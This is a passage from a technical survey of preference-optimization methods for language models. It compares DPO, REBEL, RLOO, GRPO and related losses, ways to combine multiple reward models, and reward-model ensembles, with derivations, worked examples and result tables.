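If the fit were perfect, the new policy would be exactly the optimum of that round's objective. Real fits are imperfect, so Gao and colleagues also bound the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error on the sampled pairs and $T$ the number of rounds. Choose any comparison policy $\pi^*$, and let $C$ be the largest ratio of its probability for a response to the probability under the source of $y'$. At least one policy from the run then has an expected reward that falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by no more than a constant times

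$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}}+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}$$

The guarantee is useful only for comparison policies whose responses the sampler produces reasonably often, so it has the same coverage problem as other on-policy methods.

REBEL measures the gap from the latest policy, so its stopping points apply to each round, not to the whole run. After three perfect rounds with $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratio gap between A and B relative to the starting policy would be 24 instead of 8. Fisch and colleagues independently developed the same squared loss for fixed datasets, but they keep the reference model fixed. They prove that the minimum of their loss solves the original KL-regularized objective if the training pairs cover every prompt and every response. The proof does not require preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

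### From pairs to groups

Squared regression can do without a rule for choosing pairs. For each of $K$ responses, let $e_k$ be the difference between its implicit reward and its score:

$$e_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}-r(x,y_k)$$

For any two responses, $e_i-e_j$ is the implicit margin minus the reward margin. Adding the squares over all pairs gives

$$\sum_{i<j}(e_i-e_j)^2=K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k-\bar e)^2$$

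where $\bar e$ is the group average. Regression on all six pairs is therefore the same as comparing each response with the average of its group. *GVPO* (2025) and its successor *GVPO++* (2026) build their losses on this idea and train the policy to match centred implicit rewards to centred scores.

Sun and colleagues subtract the average of the other $K-1$ responses instead. This *leave-one-out* difference, $\hat e_k$, equals $\frac{K}{K-1}(e_k-\bar e)$, so only a constant factor changes. The loss and its gradient are

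$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat e_k^{\,2}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\frac{\beta K}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat e_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

Now let $R_k=-e_k=r(x,y_k)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}$. This is the score minus the response's own contribution to the KL penalty. A gradient-descent step on the loss moves the parameters in the direction

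$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

This is the gradient of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a standard policy-gradient method. RLOO makes a response more likely if its penalized score is above the average of the others and less likely otherwise. The two methods are the same when the responses come from the current policy. REBEL's first gradient step on a batch of on-policy pairs is also a two-response RLOO step, apart from the KL term. On later steps, REBEL continues towards its fixed regression target.

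GRPO also measures each score against the group's average but, in its original form, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The backward KL distance extends to groups as well. It turns the implicit rewards and the scores into two probability distributions over the $K$ responses and trains the first to match the second. For the four responses in the running example, before any training, the methods push as follows (plus means more likely):

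| Method | A (2.0) | B (1.2) | C (1.0) | D (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-label DPO, best against worst | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hard-label DPO, all six pairs | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Squared loss or RLOO | +1.47 | +0.40 | +0.13 | −2.00 |
| GRPO | +1.17 | +0.32 | +0.11 | −1.59 |
| Backward KL over the group | +0.28 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.21 |

The RLOO and GRPO rows have the same proportions because each method multiplies the distances from the average by a constant. Both push hardest against D, an outlier. Backward KL mainly makes A more likely, and it makes B slightly less likely even though B scores above the average. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also matches the policy to a target distribution over the group. With two responses, its loss reduces to a DPO-like loss with soft targets, but it measures change from the latest policy, as REBEL does.

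GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the relative sizes of margins within a prompt but loses their absolute size. If all four scores were ten times closer together, the RLOO pushes would be ten times smaller, while the GRPO pushes would stay the same. With a noisy reward model, a group of near-ties can therefore affect training as much as a group with clear differences. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division.

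When every response is simply right or wrong, the link to pairs is exact. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect responses and without PPO's limits on the update, the GRPO step is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and incorrect responses. The difference in brackets is the average of the DPO directions over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. GRPO and DPO thus use the same building blocks with different positive weights. The GRPO factor is 0.5 if four of eight responses are correct and 0.33 if only one is. Without division by the standard deviation, these factors would be 0.25 and 0.11. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same factor and identifies it as the standard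 deviation of the group's rewards.

### NVIDIA's controlled study

Most comparisons of these losses train on one dataset and test on an unrelated benchmark, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues found that scores on the MT-Bench benchmark fluctuated too much during training to show any trend. They designed a cleaner test that treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as ground truth. They used this model both to score the training responses and to evaluate the trained policies.

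The policies were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on answers from a larger NVIDIA model. They used 120,000 prompts from LMSYS-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For offline pairs, they took the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random one as rejected. The results below are win rates against the fine-tuned starting model on new prompts from the same collection:

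| Loss | Responses per prompt | Training | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | 2 | Offline | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 2 | Offline | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | 2 | Offline | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Backward KL | 2 | Offline | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Backward KL | 4 | Offline | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Squared, leave-one-out | 2 | Offline | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Squared, leave-one-out | 4 | Offline | 60.1% | 76.1% |
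| Backward KL | 4 | Online | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared, leave-one-out (RLOO) | 4 | Online | 77.9% | 78.5% |

KTO, which learns from separate responses marked good or bad, and the squared loss both did worse than DPO, SimPO and backward KL. Surprisingly, backward KL gained nothing over hard-label DPO, even though it had exact margins from the true judge. One possible reason is that offline training passed over the data only once and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation reward. Stopping early may have kept DPO from pushing the two responses in a pair too far apart.

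Using four responses instead of two made little difference offline. Training online helped with both losses and at both sizes. The online 70B runs used at most 13% of the prompts, while the offline runs used all of them.

Among the online runs, backward KL did better than RLOO, especially for the 70B policy. Its reward rose faster, its KL divergence from the reference model grew more slowly, and none of its runs failed, while several RLOO runs crashed partway through. The unbounded weights of the squared loss may have caused the crashes, although Sun and colleagues did not test this. The 70B results come from a single run for each setting.

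The study has no online DPO run, so it can't show whether using the margin works better than using hard labels when the policy keeps sampling new responses. Its online runs also had an advantage that ordinary training lacks, because their scorer was the true judge.

Sun and colleagues then repeated the whole process, using each trained policy as the starting point and reference model for the next round. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the 70B win rates against the original fine-tuned model were:

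| Training with backward KL | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline within each round | 79.3% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| Online within each round | 85.5% | 88.0% | 93.8% |

Offline training almost caught up, because generating new responses before each round removed much of the mismatch between data and policy. Hard-label DPO also gained from repetition, and its win rate with the 8B policy rose from 68.6% to 84.5% over three offline rounds. Some of these gains may come from looser regularization, because a new reference model in each round lets the policy move as far again as it did in the round before, much as a lower $\beta$ would. Sun and colleagues consider new references safer than a lower $\beta$ because each one is a policy they have already checked. New prompts added in later rounds may also have contributed to the gains.

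### Margins against hard labels

Gao and colleagues made the online comparison that the NVIDIA study lacks. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and ran online DPO, which they call iterative DPO, by replacing REBEL's squared loss with the DPO loss. GPT-4 then compared 600 summaries from each policy with summaries written by people:

| Method | 1.4B policy | 2.8B policy | 6.9B policy |
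|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 24.9% | 28.2% | 45.2% |
| Offline DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Online DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | not reported |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| RLOO, four responses | not reported | not reported | 77.9% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

REBEL beat online DPO by 8 points with the smallest policy and by 7 with the 2.8-billion-parameter one. This is the best direct evidence here that margins help in online training. REBEL also beat PPO by about 3 points at both sizes. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL, PPO and RLOO were practically tied, and the PPO and RLOO figures come from other papers.

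PPO trains a second network, the *value model*, to predict future reward, so four large models must fit in memory at once. REBEL has no value model. In the researchers' measurements, REBEL ran faster and used less memory than PPO or four-response RLOO, and it needed about as much time and memory as online DPO.

REBEL's advantage over DPO was smaller on a stronger model. Gao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, paired the best with the worst, and trained one policy with REBEL and another with DPO on the same pairs. REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%, but without the correction the rates were nearly equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%. Their Arena-Hard scores were also close, at 34.5 and 34.0. Two further rounds of REBEL raised the corrected win rate to 49.7% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0. Gao and colleagues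 suspect overfitting to the prompts.

Amini and colleagues found that offsets helped most when data were scarce. They steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews and plotted the reward against the KL divergence for many values of $\beta$. With 5,000 pairs, the offset loss produced every policy on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which no other policy had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. In another experiment, with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset loss cut the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model's text almost in half, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO reduced it nearly as much as the offset loss did.

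The shape of the offset also mattered. Amini and colleagues usually set it to the logarithm of the score difference. For film reviews, this reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, whereas an offset equal to the raw difference reached the same reward at a divergence of about 1. The logarithm is negative for differences below 1, so it reduces the weight of close pairs. In the running example, it would lower the starting weight of A–B from 0.5 to 0.44 and raise that of A–D to 0.72. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving close pairs less weight.

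All of these offset experiments were offline. The results were less clear on summarization, where the offsets came from human quality ratings. On only 100 test prompts, the offset policy beat the DPO policy in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature.

### Online DPO against GRPO

GRPO uses every sampled response and DPO usually uses two, but GRPO has not performed consistently better. In the chat results of Lanchantin and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the judge, each method led on one of the two benchmarks. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which makes it almost the same as RLOO.

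Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to use the discarded responses. On maths problems, they averaged the DPO loss over every pair of one correct and one incorrect response, and in another run they added the GRPO loss to this average. Neither change made a substantial difference. All correct answers in those runs had the same reward, so the runs did not test whether margins of different sizes would help.

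DPO needs less memory during an update because it trains on only two responses per prompt. However, Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge. Raising *epsilon*, a small constant in the Adam optimizer that limits its steps when gradients are tiny, made this less common.

GRPO has done better in some other settings. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trains image generators and reports that GRPO clearly beat online DPO, which in turn beat offline DPO. Its online DPO used the best and worst image from each group, but updated the model that generated the images only every 40 steps. Online DPO could also collapse when $\beta$ was very small. In language models, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared many methods under identical conditions and found that a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters. The ranking of methods changed with model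 size, and none of the 20 DPO variants tested beat the original. Methods with the same pairwise directions can evidently perform differently, because the weights and the choice of responses also matter.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression* (DAR), compared methods that learn from an AI judge's pairwise choices with methods that learn from its numerical scores. Their own method abandons the downward push on bad responses altogether. It fine-tunes the policy on all of its samples, giving each one the weight

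$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\exp\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

where $A$ is the response's normalized advantage over its group, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the policy stays close to the reference model and to the latest policy. With $\alpha+\beta=1$, the exponential factor in the running example is 3.2 for A and 0.2 for D. The loss still raises D's log-probability a little, but D loses ground because A's weight is 16 times as large.

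GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained policies' responses with reference answers:

| Method | Signal | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Pairwise choices | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| RLOO | Scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| PPO | Scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several samples | Scores | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | Scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

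RLOO and online DPO finished within 2 points of each other on all three tasks, although RLOO used the scores and DPO used only the pairwise choices. The scores also agreed with human preferences more often than the pairwise choices did for every judge that He and colleagues tested. DAR's lead on summarization is therefore unlikely to come from the margins alone. Fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring sample did as well as DAR on that task without using the size of any margin, though its summaries averaged 409 characters and DAR's averaged 250.

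## Combining reward models for different aims

All the losses so far use a single score per response. Developers usually want several things from a language model, and they may have a separate reward model for each. If two reward models for the same aim rank responses differently, at least one must be wrong, but reward models for different aims can do so even when both are accurate. For example, when a user asks how to get a job under a false identity, the most informative answer is not the safest one. Accurate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness will therefore rank the responses in opposite orders, and better training data for either model won't remove the conflict.

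### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine $K$ reward models is to give each one a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, and sum the weighted scores. The reward margins combine in the same way:

$$r_w(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,r_k(x,y), \qquad \Delta_w=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\Delta_k$$

The combined score replaces the single score in the training loop. Ranking the responses by combined score determines which one becomes the chosen response, and the difference between two responses' scores is the margin for any loss that uses one. The arbitrary offset that each reward model adds to all scores for a prompt still cancels when responses to that prompt are compared.

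Suppose the scores in the running example, 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, measure helpfulness. A second reward model measures harmlessness and scores A at −1.0 and B at 0.6. With a weight of 0.5 on each reward model, A's combined score is 0.5 and B's is 0.9, so B now scores higher by 0.4.

Dividing the harmlessness scores by four gives A −0.25 and B 0.15. The harmlessness model still ranks B above A, but A now has the higher combined score, 0.875 to B's 0.675. Keeping the original scores and changing the weights to 80% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness would produce the same labels, because rescaling one model's scores changes how much they count in the combined score.

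Bradley–Terry training gives each reward model a scale, but the scale measures how predictably people choose one answer over another, not how much the difference matters. If nearly everyone notices that one answer is slightly safer, the gap between the two answers' harmlessness scores will be wide even though the difference in safety is small.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Developers often normalize the scores before adding them. Every normalization assumes something about which differences are equally important:

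| Normalization | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Map each model's range of scores to 0–1 | The full range of each model matters equally |
| Divide by the standard deviation over the dataset | A typical difference matters equally for each aim, and the offsets between prompts do not distort the spread |
| Divide by the standard deviation within each prompt | Every aim matters equally on every prompt, even if the responses barely differ on one of them |
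| Convert to the log-probability of beating a reference response | Each aim has a suitable reference response, and judgements on different aims are independent |

Putting the reward models' scores on a common range is the simplest choice, but Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *STAGE* that this does not make the scores comparable in meaning.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately within each prompt, then adds the results. This addresses a flaw in applying GRPO to a sum of rewards. Suppose two yes-or-no rewards apply to two responses, and one response fails both. GRPO divides the summed rewards by their standard deviation, so the other response gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO to call software tools did better on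 both correctness and formatting than one trained with GRPO.

The normalization in *GDPO* is another form of implicit weighting, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) notes. In the basic loop, which samples two responses per prompt, normalizing an aim's two scores always gives the same pair of values, one positive and one negative, however far apart the originals were. A and B would therefore tie under equal weights, and under any other weights the more heavily weighted aim would decide every conflict.

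Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead ask how likely a response is to be good on every aim. They call a response good on an aim if people would prefer it to a reference response, and they maximize

$$u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Each term is the log-probability of beating the reference on one aim. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the log-probability of beating it on all of them. For example, a response with a 90% chance on each of two aims has the same total raw reward as one with chances of 45% and 99%, because the second response's excellent score on one aim makes up for its poor score on the other. But the first response has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both aims, while the second has a 45% chance.

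If the reference scores in the running example are all zero, B has a 50% chance of being good on both aims and A has a 24% chance. If we divide the harmlessness scores by four, B still leads, but only by 41% to 39%. The transformation reduces the result's sensitivity to scale but doesn't eliminate it.

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. Their transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, as measured by a larger reward model. The choice of reference replaces the weights in setting the balance between aims. A lower reference for one aim is easier to beat, so training shifts to the other aim sooner. The reference must also vary with the prompt, because the logarithm of a logistic function doesn't preserve differences between scores, so the arbitrary offsets no longer cancel. In a test on helpfulness alone, using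 the same reference score for every prompt did worse than leaving the rewards untransformed.

### One policy for many sets of weights

Users differ in how they would trade one aim against another, and training a separate policy for every set of weights is expensive. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train a single policy that takes the weights as part of its prompt. Each step of their method, MO-ODPO, works as follows:

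1. Draw a prompt and a random set of weights, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Sample two responses to this longer prompt from the current policy.
4. Score both responses with every reward model, giving the reward models only the original prompt.
5. Scale the scores roughly to the range from 0 to 1, multiply them by the weights and add them up.
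6. Mark the response with the higher total as chosen and take an ordinary DPO step, using the longer prompt.

With the unscaled scores of the running example, A wins when helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight, and B wins when it has less, so the same pair can have opposite labels under different weights. To fit both labels, the policy must make its answers depend on the weights in the prompt. Users can then change the weights without retraining the policy.

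Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two benchmarks with conflicting aims. One used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The other used summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward model for overall quality, which favoured full summaries, and another for whether the post supports the summary, which favoured short ones. They compared MO-ODPO with four other ways of producing adjustable policies:

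- *Rewarded Soups* trains one specialist policy per aim with reinforcement learning and averages their parameters according to the weights.
- *ODPO Soups* does the same with specialists trained by online DPO.
- *P-MORL* puts the weights in the prompt, as MO-ODPO does, but trains with reinforcement learning.
- *Rewards-in-Context* puts target scores in the prompt and fine-tunes on selected responses.

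They ran each method at 11 settings of the weights and plotted its Pareto front, this time with the average scores on the two aims as the axes. MO-ODPO's front dominated every baseline's except that of ODPO Soups, whose specialists scored highest on each aim. MO-ODPO offered better trade-offs between these extremes, because each specialist did poorly on the aim it had not trained on.

These fronts are measured with the same reward models used in training, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the responses. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 percentage points higher than the baselines', and its lead was smallest over P-MORL. Some of the advantage came from longer responses. With a length penalty, MO-ODPO still led, but the fronts were much closer together. Every result comes from a single run.

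### Which weights to train on

MO-ODPO draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how balanced they are. With $\alpha=1$, every combination is equally likely. Smaller values favour extreme weights, and larger values favour nearly equal ones.

With a bad choice of $\alpha$, the policy did not respond properly to the weights. On the assistant benchmark, a low $\alpha$ produced a policy that could be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summarization, a high $\alpha$ produced a policy that made much the same trade-off whatever the weights. Gupta and colleagues tried several values and found that 1.0 and 0.7 worked best, respectively.

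*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) found a similar reversal with PPO. Nearly equal weights worked for helpfulness and harmlessness, but ruined the trade-off between helpfulness and humour. The paper's method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training to draw more of the weights on which the current policy earns the lowest combined reward. It produced the best front on most of the paper's tasks and took about 9 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any alternative. MAESTRO removes the search for $\alpha$, though none of these experiments combined it with online DPO.

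Another option is to predict suitable weights from the prompt. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses every reward model to score responses that people preferred, then trains a small network to give more weight to the aims with higher scores. However, a high score doesn't show that an aim matters. A good recipe may score very high on harmlessness because recipes are rarely dangerous.

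### A second reward model inside an offline loss

An earlier method, MODPO, combines aims without sampling any new responses. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from a fixed set of preference pairs for one aim and use reward models for the others. Suppose people labelled the pairs for helpfulness, and $\Delta_2$ is the harmlessness model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

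$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat\Delta-w_2\Delta_2}{w_1}\right)$$

At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the implicit margin $\hat\Delta$ equals the combined reward margin $w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2$. Solving for the helpfulness margin $\Delta_1$ gives the fraction in the loss, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts this margin into the probability of the human label.

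Suppose the weights are equal and the label favours A over B. Since $\Delta_2=-1.6$, the fraction starts at 1.6 instead of zero, so the loss pushes only weakly towards A. If people prefer A 69% of the time, as the helpfulness scores imply, the pushes from the two possible labels balance at $\hat\Delta=-0.4$. The policy then favours B by the same margin as under the weighted sum, even though most labels favour A.

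MODPO uses the size of the harmlessness margin, while MO-ODPO uses only the order of the combined scores. But MODPO needs a separate policy for each set of weights and learns from responses that may no longer resemble the policy's own. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO matched or beat multi-objective reinforcement learning with about a third of the computing resources. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, it did well on the assistant benchmark but poorly on summarization. They suggest that the datasets behind the two summary aims may have been too different.

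### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

Even with perfectly scaled scores, a weighted sum can fail to favor a good compromise. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, another scores 0 and 5, and a third scores 2 on both. With equal weights, the totals are 2.5, 2.5 and 2. With any other weights that sum to 1, one of the extreme responses totals more than 2.5. The balanced response never has the highest total, although neither of the others beats it on both aims. With equal weights, it would be the rejected response in a pair made from the best and worst responses.

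Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain the problem geometrically. Maximizing a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line inwards until it touches the set of possible outcomes. Changing the weights tilts the line, but it cannot touch a point inside a dent in the set's edge at any angle.

This argument does not hold if policies may choose at random. Linear weights can then find every trade-off on the front, according to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024). In the example, a policy that gives each extreme response half the time averages 2.5 on both aims, which beats the balanced response. Language models sample at random, so in principle the dent disappears. Lu and colleagues reply that the relation between a network's parameters and its scores is far from linear, so training may not reach these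 ideal policies.

The averages also don't show that half of the random policy's answers are unhelpful and the other half are unsafe, which users would notice. If every answer has to be acceptable, a non-linear combination is a better target than the average. With reference scores of zero, Wang and colleagues' formula gives the balanced response a 78% chance of being good on both aims, compared with 50% for each extreme response.

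### Changing the weights during training

Fixed weights can also waste training, because a policy may soon do well on an easy aim such as brevity while a hard one still needs work. Lu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first keeps the user's weights but multiplies all rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest policy has extended the front. They tested it on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using accuracy, brevity and clarity as the aims. It beat fixed weights on all three aims in four of nine comparisons, and results were mixed in the other five. Since the factor is the same for every response, it would have no effect on hard-label DPO, which uses only the order of the responses' rewards.

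Their second method changes the balance by estimating from the gradients how much learning each aim would improve the model overall, then giving more weight to the aims that would improve it more. With GRPO on the same maths problems, its Pareto front dominated those from three sets of fixed weights. In online DPO, such a shift in weight would change which response is labelled as preferred in pairs where the aims conflict.

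Tong and colleagues also vary when each aim enters training. *STAGE* starts with a few of the hardest aims and adds another once the scores steady or a time limit passes. Within each stage, an aim on which a response scores badly gets more weight, up to 2.7 times that of an aim with a perfect score. With 15 aims and PPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 62.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 52.4 before training and 57.6 for the best alternative. The size of the lead is uncertain because Tong and colleagues had to adapt several alternatives to fit the same budget.

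### Combining gradients instead of scores

Adding the reward models' scores before labelling gives each pair of responses a single label. Another method is to label the pair separately for each aim, compute a DPO gradient from each label, and take a weighted average of the gradients. If the labels conflict, the gradients for that pair point in opposite directions. Before training, they cancel completely if the weights are equal. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined gradient favours the response preferred under the more heavily weighted aim, with 60% of the strength it would have if the labels agreed.

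Such conflicts are common. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, labelled 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries for quality and brevity, and the two labels disagreed on 60% of them. No update can satisfy both labels on one such pair, but an update based on a whole batch may still improve both aims. Their method, RACO, looks for one in three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_k w_k g_k$.
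2. Find a mixture of the separate gradients that helps the aim that $g_0$ serves worst, and limit each aim's share of the mixture to its weight $w_k$.
3. Add this correction to $g_0$, with its length limited to a fixed fraction of the length of $g_0$.

The limit in the second step keeps the correction from favouring an aim the user considers unimportant. When quality had 80% of the weight in training a Llama model, RACO improved both quality and brevity, while the other methods improved only quality. On safety data, GPT-5.1 preferred RACO's responses in 53% to 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had 80% of the weight, but in as few as 43% when helpfulness had only 20%. These experiments used fixed pairs and no reward models.

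### Thresholds and agreement filters

Some aims need only reach an acceptable level. In their *GDPO* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights often failed when one aim was much easier than another, because the policy kept optimizing for the easy one. Models did better on the priority aim when the easy reward was conditional than when the priority aim was given a larger weight. For example, a response might earn credit for brevity only if its answer is correct.

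A similar rule could reject any response whose harmlessness score falls below zero, so A would lose to B however helpful A was. Such a cutoff is unreliable because the scores have arbitrary offsets between prompts. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt.

A stricter approach keeps only the pairs on which all the reward models agree. The label then doesn't depend on the weights or scales, so a poor choice of either can't cause a mistake. For the same reason, the remaining pairs can't teach the policy how to trade one aim against another. The filter would drop A and B, for example, where the label depends on whether a safer answer is worth some loss of detail.

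The filter also discards more data with every added aim. If the aims were unrelated, two would agree on half of the pairs, four on one in eight, and 15 on one in 16,384. Real aims overlap, but when Tong and colleagues applied a strict filter with 15 aims to a dataset of 20,000 prompts, fewer than 2,000 pairs remained.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether conflicting pairs are worth keeping. Policies generated new pairs in each of six rounds, reward models labelled a selection of them for separate aims, and the researchers combined the gradients with RACO's method. They used three language models and three datasets with two, four or five aims. Excluding the conflicting pairs, while keeping the number of labels the same, lowered the average reward in all nine settings. Because the same reward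 models supplied the labels and the final scores, the result shows that keeping conflicting pairs raises a policy's scores from those models, but not that people would prefer its answers.

Agreement filters may still be useful when the evaluators measure much the same thing. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept only the policy's responses that passed a consensus test among several evaluators, and reported that this worked for general instruction following.

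## When reward models for the same aim disagree

When two reward models for helpfulness rank responses A and B in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about the pair. Developers can train an *ensemble* of several reward models for the same aim and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a label is unreliable. This takes extra computing but no new human judgements.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

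Preference data determine a reward model's behaviour only on responses like those in the data. If the more detailed answer in each training pair is usually also the longer one, a model that has learned to reward detail and a model that has learned to reward length will predict people's choices about equally well. They will disagree about a long answer full of padding, which is rare in the data but easy for a policy to learn to produce. The reward is *underdetermined*, meaning that many reward functions fit the comparisons but differ on other responses. Unlike the arbitrary offset between prompts, these differences change which response scores higher.

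Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how large the differences are. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

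On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the 25 models were almost interchangeable. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their choices differed much more when they had to pick the best of several new summaries:

| Summaries to choose from | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% |
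| 16 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% |

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because 64 summaries include many near-ties. But the models also overrated their own picks. Choosing the best of 64 raised the average score by 2.2 points when scored by the model that made the choice, by 2.0 when scored by models with the same pretraining, and by 1.7 when scored by models with different pretraining.

As reinforcement learning trained a policy against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of its new summaries became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The policy had become tuned to the particular reward model it was trained against.

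### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose three helpfulness models give A–B margins of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3. For now, let B be the baseline, with a score of zero under every model, so that A's three scores equal the margins. The common rules give different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | A by 0.33 |
| Minimum | B by 0.3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | A by 0.23 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | B by 0.13 |
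| Majority vote | A, by two votes to one |
| Filter that requires agreement | Pair dropped |

With hard-label DPO, the mean, the majority vote and the mild variance penalty all give the same update, because only the order of the responses matters. A loss that uses the margin would also distinguish 0.33 from 0.23.

The minimum and the penalized means are *pessimistic* rules, which lower a response's score when the models disagree about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty with an adjustable strength $\lambda$:

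$$\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

In the example, the penalty reverses the label once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.5.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. Imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the models with the lowest scores, but pays a price $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The score after the adversary's best move is

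$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\tau}\right)$$

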